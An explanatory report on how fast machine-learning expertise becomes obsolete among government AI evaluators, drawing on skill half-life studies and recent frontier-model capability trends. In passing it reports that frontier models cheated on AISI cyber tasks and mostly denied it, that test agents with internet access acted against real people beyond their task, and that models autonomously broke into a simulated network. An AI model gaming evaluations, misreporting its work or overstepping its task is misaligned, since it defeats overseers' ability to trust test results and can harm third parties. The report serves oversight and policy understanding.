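# How fast machine-learning expertise goes out of date among government technical staff

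## Who the government's AI specialists are and what they need to know

Several governments employ scientists, engineers and security researchers to examine frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Private companies build nearly all of these models and keep changing them, so what a government specialist learned on one generation may be a poor guide to the next. How much of that knowledge goes out of date, and how quickly, depends on the specialist's work and the kind of knowledge it requires.

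### How developers make and release a frontier model

A model is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. Developers begin with pretraining, the largest training stage, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. Software splits the text into tokens, fragments about the size of a short word. Given a stretch of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the actual next token. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned grammar, facts and programming languages, but it is still a poor assistant because it only continues text. If given a question, it may well continue with more questions.

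Later training turns this into a product. Developers show the model examples of good answers, then let it produce its own answers and reinforce the ones that human raters or automatic checks score highly. They also train it to refuse dangerous requests. Testers need to know that a refusal is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability, because what a model can do is partly separate from what it is disposed to do.

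Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. A reasoning model's performance depends partly on test-time compute, the amount of computing it is allowed to use while working on a task. Testers often cap this by limiting the number of tokens.

An agent is a model that takes many steps on its own to finish a task, using ordinary software such as a web browser or a command line as tools. A separate program passes the model's instructions to the tool, returns the result to the model, and repeats this until the model stops or the budget runs out. NIST, the US standards agency, describes agents as automating complex tasks on a user's behalf.

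Models also differ in who holds their parameters. The developer of a closed model keeps them, so outsiders can use the model only through the developer, who can change or withdraw it at any time. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run the model on their own computers.

### Who employs the specialists

In Britain the main employer of government AI specialists is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. AISI tests leading models before and after release, researches ways to make them safer and informs policymakers. Its technical staff come from companies, universities and non-profit laboratories. AISI needs a developer's permission to test a model before release, known as pre-deployment access, and that permission is not assured. *OpenAI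 and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the two companies would not give AISI their new models to test.

The American counterpart is NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and NIST (2025) announced the Commerce Secretary's plan to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The present name matches the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence" (SI). NASA revised Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024) to use the new term, citing an executive order of 29 September 2026. ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that the centre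 has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

The European AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. According to the Commission's *European AI Office*, it can evaluate models, request information from their providers and apply sanctions. Most staff in its AI safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The same article quotes a commissioner as saying that from August 2026 developers would have to grant access to their models where necessary. CAISI has no such power and relies on voluntary agreements.

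National cybersecurity agencies make up the remaining group. They protect computer networks in general and began working on AI because attackers now use it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) collects reports of attacks and advises AISI on its tests. Its US equivalent, CISA, has rehearsed with private companies how to respond to an attack involving an AI-enabled system (SecurityWeek, *Artificial Intelligence*).

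### What the work consists of

The most visible task is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. AISI's hardest cybersecurity evaluation is Zero Energy, a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models in the title broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The designers had not deliberately left a way in. Preparing a test like this takes a good deal of judgement, since somebody has to build a realistic network, define success, choose the number of runs and decide which tools the agent gets.

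AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the result measures the models' ability but doesn't show how easily a member of the public could get the same help from the released product. Answering that question takes red teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it with permission. AISI has a red team, and *Expression of Interest*, AISI's standing call for recruits, describes the team's job as finding and stress-testing vulnerabilities in frontier systems.

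Other staff spend much of their time reading developers' documents. A reposted version of AISI's 2026 advertisement for a Model Transparency team, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, mentions contributing to safety case reviews. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The AI Office in Brussels sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The officials who read the replies need to notice what a company has left out, which is harder than checking what it included.

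Government AI specialists also advise ministers. On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026), and he read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. According to the transcript, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the directors think that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that on the present course capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They said they were highly uncertain about this. At the same hearing Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must keep control of AI, a call the Prime Minister's Office announced in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026). A prime minister cannot personally check the directors' judgement, so it matters a great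 deal that they are up to date.

### Foundations, methods and current facts

It helps to sort what these specialists know by how tightly it is bound to a particular generation of models.

Specialists need a foundation in statistics, experimental design and programming. For example, statistics helps them interpret a result that Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, where the model solved the Zero Energy range in all 12 of its runs. If the runs are independent and the true success rate is 75%, the chance of 12 successes in a row is about 3% (0.75 multiplied by itself twelve times is roughly 0.03). At a true rate of 90%, the chance is 28%. The result is therefore strong evidence against a success rate of 75% or lower, but it cannot distinguish a rate of 90% from one of 99%. The same calculation applies to any series of independent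 trials, so new models will not make it out of date. Specialists can still apply such methods carelessly, and in its guidance document AI 800-3, NIST argues that evaluators should adopt an explicit statistical model for analysing their results.

Methods are the ways of testing a model. They include elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability in a test through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Methods stay useful longer than facts about any single model, but they also go out of date, as some did in 2026. AISI used to give agents internet access in certain cyber tests because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents used it to act against real people, well outside their task. AISI then paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened internet access, added monitoring during tests and reassessed how it designs them, according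 to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The original reasoning was sound, but internet access presumably carried less risk when agents could do little with it.

Scoring has had similar trouble. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI found cheating on cyber tasks in all five frontier models it checked, and that most did not admit it when asked. A tester who records only whether the model reached the goal would count some of those runs as successes. The shared vocabulary is also being revised, and a draft list of attack types and terms from NIST (2026) concentrates on attacks against agents.

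Current facts are what today's models can do and which tools work on them, including how far open-weight models trail closed ones. That gap affects how long a government has before a dangerous ability in a company's product becomes free to download. Through most of 2025, AISI measured the gap in cyber skills at 6 to 10 months. For two more recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, it found a gap of 4 to 7 months. An adviser who still quotes the older figure is now misleading people, even though the figure was correct when they learned it.

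The layers are not sharply separated. Programming is a foundation, for example, but knowing which software package runs agent tests properly this month is a current fact. Most tasks draw on all of the layers, in different proportions. Someone designing an evaluation relies on foundations and methods, and will learn many of the current facts by running it. Someone briefing a minister relies heavily on current facts, but often hasn't worked with a model that week. Current facts, which are the most likely to change, therefore matter most in a job that offers few chances to update them.

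### Obsolete, forgotten or never known

Knowledge becomes obsolete when the field changes and what a specialist still remembers is no longer useful for the systems they work with. Forgetting is different because it would happen even if the field stayed the same. A specialist may also never have had the knowledge, which managers can easily mistake for obsolescence or forgetting.

In principle, two exams could distinguish forgetting, never having known, and obsolescence, one written in the year the specialist last did hands-on work and one written today. A specialist who fails the old exam but could once have passed it has forgotten the material, while one who couldn't have passed it even then never knew it. Passing the old exam and failing the new one suggests obsolescence. However, the new exam will include questions that nobody could have answered in the earlier year. Each missing answer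 is something the specialist never knew, but together they reduce the share of the job that the older knowledge covers. Obsolescence therefore makes more sense as a property of a body of knowledge than of a single fact. Half-life measures it this way, as the time a body of knowledge takes to lose half its usefulness.

Old notes or a refresher course will restore forgotten knowledge, but old notes reinforce knowledge that is obsolete. People also tend to notice when they have forgotten something, because they can't recall it. They may not notice that a belief is obsolete, because it comes to mind as easily as before.

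A hypothetical tester leaves an AI company in early 2024 for a policy post in a ministry and does no hands-on work for nearly three years. In December 2026, her department asks her whether a new AI agent could break into a company network.

Her grounding in the fundamentals helps her ask how many runs the testers did, what they counted as success and what they compared the results with. She has simply forgotten the formula for a confidence interval, and she can relearn it from a textbook in ten minutes.

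Her knowledge of methods is only partly out of date. She knows that a poor first result means little until testers have tried hard to draw the ability out, and that is still true. Her specific techniques are less useful now. A common way to raise a model's score in her day was to tell it to think step by step, which a reasoning model does without being told. She may also give the model too little time. GPT-6.2 Astra took five hours to solve Zero Energy, so a test that cut it off after ten minutes would have recorded a failure. Unless somebody tells her about the cheating results, she has no particular reason to search the logs for cheating.

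The main risk is that her knowledge of what AI models can do is out of date. When she left her job testing these systems, it was reasonable to think that a model could help a hacker with parts of an attack but could not carry out a whole attack on a defended network alone. She may still believe this, and be confident in it because of her old job.

Another gap in her knowledge is unrelated to the passage of time. She worked on chatbots' answers and never learned how defenders monitor a company network, so she cannot tell whether the simulated network was realistic. Reading about new models would not fill that gap, but a colleague from a cybersecurity agency might be able to.

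Even specialists who still do hands-on technical work can fall out of date. AISI built its series of harder ranges after April 2026, when a model first completed its earlier simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network. Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved "for a lot longer". That forecast proved wrong within months even though AISI's staff worked with the newest models every day, but this work did mean that they were among the first to find out.

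## Measuring how fast technical knowledge loses its value

People usually express the rate of obsolescence as a half-life, a term from physics for the time in which half of a radioactive sample decays. Business articles commonly give technical skills a half-life of 2.5 to 5 years. Most of these figures go back to guesses, some of them decades old. Economists have better evidence, from job advertisements and earnings, but it doesn't yield a half-life that a government could plan with.

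### The formula and where it fails

If knowledge loses the same proportion of its value every year, its value after t years is

V(t) = V0 × 2^(−t/h)

where V0 is the value at the start and h is the half-life. Suppose that a specialist stops learning and that her knowledge has a half-life of five years. After three years its value is V0 × 2^(−3/5), or about 66% of what it was. The answer depends heavily on h:

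| Half-life | Left after 1 year | Left after 3 years | Left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 76% | 44% | 6% |
| 5 years | 87% | 66% | 25% |
| 10 years | 93% | 81% | 50% |

After a government technical employee spends three years away from hands-on work, her technical knowledge has lost about a fifth of its usefulness if its half-life is ten years, and more than half if its half-life is 2.5 years.

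Radioactive material loses a constant proportion of its atoms each year because an atom's chance of decaying does not depend on its age, but there is no such reason to expect knowledge to decay this way. Foundations, methods and current facts age at different speeds, and a mixture of them does not follow the curve. For example, a specialist might get half her usefulness from foundations with a half-life of 20 years and half from current facts with a half-life of one year. She would lose half of the total in a little over three years, mostly from current facts, and another quarter by about year 20. A manager who applied the formula to her loss over the first three years would expect about 1% to remain by year 20, when the true figure would be 25%.

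A single company's decision can also destroy the value of a skill. Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, give the example of Adobe Flash, software that once ran much of the animation on web pages. Citing a study by Horton and Tambe, they report that demand for Flash skills quickly disappeared after Apple announced that it would stop supporting the program. Flash programmers' wages did not suffer, however, because the programmers soon learned other technical skills. A skill can therefore become nearly worthless without much harm to the people who have it, if they keep learning.

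### Where the popular figures come from

The figures now in circulation for the half-life of knowledge come from people other than the economist Fritz Machlup, whom popular accounts often credit with the idea. In his 1962 book, *The Production and Distribution of Knowledge in the United States*, Machlup measured how much knowledge the country produced and distributed (Godin, 2013), not how long it stayed useful.

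Many early estimates of the half-life of technical knowledge concerned engineers. In 1963 Time magazine reported that "by one estimate" the knowledge of new engineering graduates had a half-life of about ten years. Bhayani's *Why Half Your Skills Expire Every Few Years* describes a calculation that Thomas Jones, president of the University of South Carolina, made with the same figure three years later. Jones estimated that a student puts about 4,800 hours into an engineering degree. With a ten-year half-life, 2,400 of those hours are obsolete a decade later, and replacing them takes about five hours of study a week. Jones assumed the half-life rather than measuring it, but his calculation is still a useful check on shorter estimates. A half-life of 2.5 years would require 20 hours of study a week. Few working engineers have that much time, so either 2.5 years is too short or they do most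 of their learning on the job.

Zelikoff, a professor at the Philadelphia College of Textiles and Science, published "On the Obsolescence and Retraining of Engineering Personnel" in May 1969. According to Daniel (2024), in *Let's not obsess about disappearing skills*, he estimated the rate of obsolescence from how quickly course names changed in five engineering programmes. The method was ingenious but indirect, since a department can give an old course a fashionable name or completely rewrite a course without renaming it. A reader replying in *Letters to the Editor* (1969) welcomed the attempt to quantify the problem but suspected that Zelikoff had misread the reasons for one of his findings.

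The 2.5-year figure for software dates from about 1986, before the World Wide Web existed. Smerdon wrote in *Lifelong Learning for Engineers* that a decade earlier "a group of experts" had estimated half-lives of 7.5 years for mechanical engineers, 5 for electrical engineers and 2.5 for software engineers. Hoschette (2010), in *Lifelong Learning*, dates Smerdon's article to 1996. Smerdon did not name the experts or describe their method, and he added that the numbers were surely smaller by the time he wrote.

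Hoschette also cites a guess as if it were a finding. He writes that "studies suggest" engineering knowledge has an average half-life of about five years, and he cites Smerdon for this. His definition counts whatever an engineer finds "obsolete or forgotten", but these two kinds of loss need different remedies.

Newer publications repeat the same numbers. BCG, a consulting firm, puts the half-life of the average skill at less than five years, "and half that in some tech fields", but names no source. BCG was summarising work with Harvard researchers that Tamayo, Doumi and colleagues (2023) published in the Harvard Business Review as *Reskilling in the Age of AI*. Gallagher, an insurance broker and consultancy, attributes the five-year figure to a 2011 book, *A New Culture of Learning*, but cites an article by Adobe (2020) that mentions the book. Gallagher gives no reference for its figure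 of 2.5 years for IT and data analysis.

Some figures come from named experts. McGee (2019), in *Taking the half-life of knowledge seriously*, quotes James Plummer, then dean of engineering at Stanford, who put the half-life of engineering knowledge at three to five years. The estimate closest to government AI staff comes from Kian Katanforoosh, a Stanford lecturer, who has suggested about four years for skills in general and closer to two in digital fields like AI, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Compression of Skill Longevity*. Both men know their fields well and may be right, but these are opinions, and agreement among them is weak evidence when the people giving them have probably all heard the same numbers. Many of those who repeat the figures also have something to sell. New Electronics' *Engineering Knowledge Half Life* is suitably doubtful about a two-year half-life found on the website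 of a company promoting its training services.

Daniel's more basic objection is that most of the skills employers want do not expire. He cites an analysis of 80 million job postings in which seven of the ten most requested skills were durable ones that recur year after year. This is a fair reply to the claim that all skills are decaying quickly. It is less reassuring about specialists, because many of his durable skills are general ones such as communication, and a clear communicator can still give a minister an outdated account of what AI agents can do.

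### What employers stopped asking for

To measure changes in skills directly, Deming and Noray used data from Burning Glass Technologies, which collected vacancies from more than 40,000 online job boards and company websites and converted each advertisement into a list of skills. Their sample has about 22.7 million vacancies from 2007 and 2019, roughly 80% of them from 2019. It includes 15,003 distinct skills, and the average advertisement lists nine.

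Deming and Noray counted a skill as old if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2007 and by 2019 had vanished or become at most one-fifth as frequent. They counted a skill as new if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2019 and had either not existed in 2007 or become at least 20 times more frequent. They admit that the cut-offs are arbitrary but report that other choices give similar results. To avoid mistaking a change in who advertises online for a change in the work, they compared vacancies for the same occupation, at the same employer, in the same city. They also adjusted for the number of skills listed and for the education and experience required.

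About 29% of vacancies in 2019 listed at least one new skill. In computer and mathematical jobs the share was 47%, while in education, law and social services it was below 20%. Obsolete skills followed a similar pattern. About 16% of computer and mathematical vacancies in 2007 listed a skill that was obsolete by 2019, and education and healthcare had the lowest shares.

Specific software accounted for around a third of the turnover. The programming languages Python and R were among the fastest-growing requirements, while Flash and the Solaris operating system were among those employers dropped. The share of vacancies in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) that asked for machine learning or AI rose from 3.9% to 20.4%.

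In computing and engineering, employers asked for new skills in about 41% of vacancies, whether they wanted a beginner or someone with more than 12 years' experience. In other occupations, employers asked for new skills less often when they wanted experienced people.

These shares should not be converted into half-lives. If the 16% of vacancies listing an obsolete skill meant that 16% of computing knowledge had lost its value in 12 years, the half-life would be about 48 years, whereas treating the 47% asking for a new skill in the same way would give about 13 years. A vacancy counts in full even when only one of its nine skills is new, and that skill may add to the old ones instead of replacing them. Employers also leave out of an advertisement whatever they take for granted. A tool that became popular in 2010 and disappeared by 2018 would not appear in a comparison of 2007 with 2019, although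 people had to learn it and then abandon it.

For their later analysis, Deming and Noray used a broader index of change. For each skill in an occupation, they calculated the difference between the shares of advertisements that mentioned it in each year, then added up the differences, counting rises and falls alike. If Python rose from 5% of advertisements to 30% and Flash fell from 10% to zero, together they would add 0.35 to the index. Computer occupations scored 4.8 and school teachers 1.6, while the average was 3.0. The index ranks occupations by how much they changed, but its scores can't be converted into years.

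### Learning against obsolescence

Since people learn at work, a job can change quickly without making its experienced workers less valuable. Deming and Noray treat a career as a race between learning and obsolescence, and in their model a worker's earnings in year t are

earnings = w × [H + (t − 1) × a] × (1 − Δ)^(t − 1)

Here w is the pay for each unit of skill in that career, H is what the worker learned at school, a is what they learn in each year of work, and Δ is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year. The term in square brackets grows with experience and the last term shrinks.

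Suppose two workers start with H = 10 and w = 1, and each learns one unit a year. After ten years, both have 20 units. In a career where 2% of tasks are new each year, the last term has fallen to 0.82 and the worker earns 16.3. At 6%, it has fallen to 0.54 and the worker earns 10.8, barely more than at the start, because the loss in value has offset nearly all the gain from learning.

A constant Δ can be converted to a half-life (6% a year corresponds to about 11 years), but Deming and Noray don't estimate Δ. They use their index to identify which careers have a higher Δ, then check whether earnings behave as the model predicts.

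Using American survey data on college graduates aged 23 to 50, Deming and Noray found that people with degrees in computer science or engineering earned about 45% more than the comparison group early in their careers, but only 33% more by age 50. The decline is tied more to the job than to the degree. Graduates of other subjects who worked in STEM occupations started with an advantage of about 40%, which fell to 20% within a decade, while the relative advantage of computer science and engineering graduates who worked in other occupations grew.

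The share of computer science and engineering graduates who work in computing or engineering also falls with age, from 59% at 26 to 41% at 50, and nearly all of the drop comes from moves into management outside STEM. Graduates who score higher on an aptitude test leave sooner. In the model, this happens because fast learners gain most in work where their learning accumulates.

Other causes could produce some of this. Promotion and access to training differ between occupations, and the main survey compares people of different ages instead of following the same people over time. Deming and Noray's historical evidence makes obsolescence a more convincing explanation. In newspaper job advertisements, the rate of change in STEM jobs more than doubled between the mid-1970s and the early 1980s, when personal computers arrived. Over about the same years, the extra pay that young STEM workers got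 compared with older ones rose from almost nothing to 18%, and it later fell when change slowed. Any half-life for technical work would therefore depend on when it was measured.

An older study, Rosen's *Measuring the Obsolescence of Knowledge* (1975), estimated half-lives from earnings, but Rosen did not believe the estimates. He separated obsolescence, which comes with the passage of calendar time, from depreciation, which comes with a person's age and includes declining health. His data were the 1959 earnings of white American men in a census sample. The decay of knowledge lowers earnings, but earnings rise for at least 15 years after graduation because people learn at work, so Rosen had to model learning too. In his model, workers accept lower pay early on in jobs that teach them something, and stop investing in new knowledge near the end of their careers. The fall in their earnings after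 that point should show the rate of decay.

Rosen's sample had fewer than 20 college graduates at each age above 60, too few to measure that fall. From the earlier part of the earnings curve he could derive only rough lower limits for the rate, about 10% a year for college graduates and 15% for high school graduates. These correspond to half-lives of at most 6.6 and 4.3 years, which he called "implausibly small". Both rates also combine obsolescence with depreciation, because he could not separate the two using a single census. The estimate may be higher for high school graduates because their knowledge decayed faster, or because college graduates were better at using what they knew to learn more.

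### The age of citations

Librarians have measured a different kind of half-life since at least 1960, when Burton and Kebler published an article on scientific and technical literature. According to *The 'Half-Life' of Periodical Literature*, the term usually means the period in which half of the literature now in active use was published. If half the references in this year's physics papers are to work from the last five years, physics literature has a half-life of five years.

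Citation counts show large differences between fields. McDowell (1982), whom Deming and Noray cite, found that citations decay faster in physics and chemistry than in history and English. Daltyboy11's blog post *The rate of obsolescence of knowledge in Software Engineering*, citing a 1982 paper that is apparently the same one, says that a physicist's knowledge loses half its value in about four years and an English professor's in more than 25.

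Citation half-life is a doubtful measure of how fast knowledge loses its value, however. Suppose the number of papers in a field doubles every two years and researchers cite papers of every age equally often. Half of all existing papers are then less than two years old, so half of all citations go to them. The field has a citation half-life of two years even though nothing in it has become obsolete. Machine learning has grown very quickly, so a short citation half-life would be hard to interpret without a correction for growth. Researchers also stop citing a result once it has entered the textbooks, although they may use it every day. Line and Sandison (1974), in *Progress in Documentation*, complained that writers on the subject very rarely defined obsolescence and often assumed it was a valid and useful idea.

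### Government staff

None of these studies covers AI specialists in government, and no published half-life for such a workforce has been found. The closest public-sector studies cover other jobs. Badiru applied half-life analysis to the US defence acquisition workforce, but he studied how performance declines as people forget. CNA's *Measuring Learning Transfer* presents a tool for predicting which skills US Navy sailors are likely to lose, and reports a trial of it on three trades, including machinist's mates. The tool relies on experts' judgements, so it is a more careful version of the method that produced the 2.5-year figure.

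A government laboratory could roughly estimate the half-life of its staff's technical knowledge from its own files. It could ask current testers how much of the advice in test plans and briefings written by its staff two years ago they would still follow. If the answer were 60%, the formula would give a half-life of about 2.7 years. Because the advice was written down, this would measure only obsolescence, not forgetting. The testers should score foundations, methods and current facts separately, because an average would obscure which of them is going out of date fastest. They would also have to list what the job now requires that the old documents leave out, or the estimated half-life would be too long.

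## What changed in frontier AI and which knowledge it displaced

There is no measured half-life for machine-learning expertise, but the field's recent history shows which beliefs failed and roughly when. Until 2024, developers improved their models mainly by scaling up pretraining. Reasoning models followed in late 2024 and useful agents in 2025, and by 2026 developers were assigning large teams of agents to single projects.

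### Larger pretraining, until 2024

In early 2024 a specialist could rely heavily on the rule that a model trained with more computing power on more data will be more capable. Researchers had shown that a model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as its training grows, so anyone who knew roughly how many chips a developer had bought could make a decent guess at how capable its next model would be. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applied the same rule by presuming that a model was powerful enough to need extra oversight if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

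Much of the testing in those years resembled an exam. The chemistry and biology tests in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* each have more than 280 open-ended questions. Human experts, mostly with PhDs, scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The best models scored below the biology experts in 2022 but overtook them at the start of 2024. If a biologist tried a model in 2022 and concluded that it knew less than she did, her conclusion was therefore out of date before reasoning models existed.

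The rule about pretraining still holds, but the assumption that little else mattered failed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that four drivers of progress have all kept working: pretraining, reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good results), test-time compute and the software around agents.

Expertise in pretraining may even have regained some value. In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved its problems around March 2026. This is weak evidence, but if it is right, knowing about pretraining was more useful for understanding OpenAI's models in 2026 than in 2025. The half-life formula cannot describe that increase because it only allows value to fall.

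### Reasoning models, from late 2024

Developers make reasoning models largely through reinforcement learning. They give a model problems with known answers and have it attempt each one many times. A program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever reasoning led to the correct ones.

Specialists used to treat a model's ability as more or less fixed once its training ended. That assumption no longer held when the same model could perform better or worse depending on test-time compute, the amount of computation it used to produce an answer. The amount of pretraining also became a poorer guide to what a model could do, since developers could improve an existing model a good deal with further training.

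The new method works best where a computer can check the answer easily, so specialists could now ask of any dangerous ability how easily success can be checked. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked for a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models and found one on three measures, all weighted towards programming and mathematics. It found no comparable speed-up on another test, which gave models no outside tools, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Breaking into a computer is easy to check, because the model either obtains the secret file or doesn't, while finding out whether a laboratory procedure will work can take weeks. Specialists who understood this difference had some reason to expect cyber skills to improve sooner than practical laboratory skills, which they would not have had from knowing only that "models are getting better".

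### Agents, in 2025

When models only answered questions, it was sensible to assess misuse by asking how much a model's advice would help someone who already meant harm. Long tasks seemed safely out of reach. According to AISI, the best models in late 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on software tasks that would take a human expert at least an hour, but by mid-2025 they succeeded more than 40% of the time. The question about advice still matters, but a specialist who asked only that would miss what a model could do by itself.

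Testing agents takes a lot of software engineering. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a non-profit research group, measures a new model. Staff first choose a scaffold, the program that connects the model to its tools, and adjust it on a small set of practice tasks. Then they run the model six times on each task in the main set, for about 1,000 runs in total. Keyword searches and other AI models flag runs in which the model may have cheated, and several people review those. The runs should take about a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks because equipment breaks and tasks need repair. A tester whose experience was in marking chatbots' answers would have had to learn most of this.

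Some of the new skills may already be losing value. On a public test of software engineering, AISI found that in late 2024 the best scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40% over the strongest model with a basic scaffold. Even a newer, stronger model with a basic scaffold did not match the previous generation's best agent. The gap has since started to narrow. AISI is unsure why; the test may have become too easy to show a difference. But if newer models depend less on scaffolds, skill at building them was most valuable for only a year or so.

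### Teams of agents, in 2026

METR's measurements are a poor guide to what many agents can do together. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many workers could share them, and a team of agents can share them in the same way. If an adviser hears that a model can manage tasks of a few hours and concludes that AI cannot finish a project that would take a person a year, they have overlooked the possibility that the project can be split into small pieces. Advisers need to learn to work out which projects can be split this way, and how anyone could supervise the agents doing them.

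Little evidence has been published on teams of AI agents, but their use has already complicated one well-known experiment. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced open-source programmers did some of their work with AI tools and some without. The tools, which used models from early 2025, slowed them down. A follow-up suggests that newer models speed programmers up, but METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the method is now unreliable. Some programmers declined to take part or held back tasks that they expected AI to speed up. Many also run agents on several tasks at once, which makes the time per task hard to define. If four agents working in parallel finish four tasks in two hours, the time per task could be counted as two hours or thirty minutes. An adviser who remembers that AI slows experienced programmers down is relying on a result that is about a year old and comes from a method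 METR has had to rethink.

### How quickly official estimates aged

The usual yardstick for agents is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR times people on each task and fits a curve for the model's chance of success, which can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon at a 50% success rate, and b is how sharply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance of success on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one. Its horizon at an 80% success rate is therefore only half an hour, so a time-horizon estimate means little without its success rate.

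Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure for METR and found that the 50% horizon on software tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the doubling time is d months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) each year, or about 3.3 when d is seven.

AISI applied the same approach to cyber tasks such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. In November 2025 it estimated a doubling time of eight months, or growth of about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 its internal estimate was 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times a year. Over two years the first estimate implies growth of 8 times and the second about 34 times, a difference that would matter a good deal to an official deciding when hospitals need stronger defences. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the February estimate alongside results for two newer models, Claude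 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which substantially exceeded both trends.

Part of the revision comes from covering a different period. The earlier report describes growth from early 2023 to mid-2025 and gives eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time. The February figure starts in late 2024, with the first reasoning models, so it leaves out the slower years. Related work also hinted at a faster pace. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put that year's doubling time on METR's software tasks at around 135 days, about four and a half months.

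AISI acknowledges other weaknesses in the estimates. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and for most tasks it relied on experts' guesses about the time needed. It also limited each model to 2.5 million tokens per task, which keeps results comparable but understates what the models can do. However, the trend does not depend on any one model, since the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when each was left out in turn. A bigger problem arose when Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, so AISI could no longer say how far the model's horizon extended.

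METR's tasks became too easy in much the same way. In January 2026 METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Its progress report for the period to February already described the larger set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models solved almost everything in it. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks.

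| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues, software, March 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| AISI, cyber, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, cyber, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Kinniment and colleagues, mostly software, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

These rows are not a single series because they cover different tasks and periods. The doubling times are more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, while a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

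The International AI Safety Report, governments' main shared summary of the science, also had to change its timetable. More than 100 experts write it, and over 30 countries and international organisations back it. When the first edition came out in January 2025, reasoning models were new and it was unclear how much they would matter. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published in Transformer, reported that millions of people were using these models daily by October. That month, the first of two "Key Updates" to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) updated the chapters on capabilities and risks. The second, in November, covered risk management and safeguards, and a new full edition appeared in February 2026.

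Nine months passed between the first edition and the first update. In that time, the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete grew by a factor of 2.2 by AISI's older estimate and 3.8 by its newer one. Interim updates shorten the wait, but experts still need months to write and review them.

### How far forecasters fell short

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and when they said "six months", six to 18 months would have been a good forecast.

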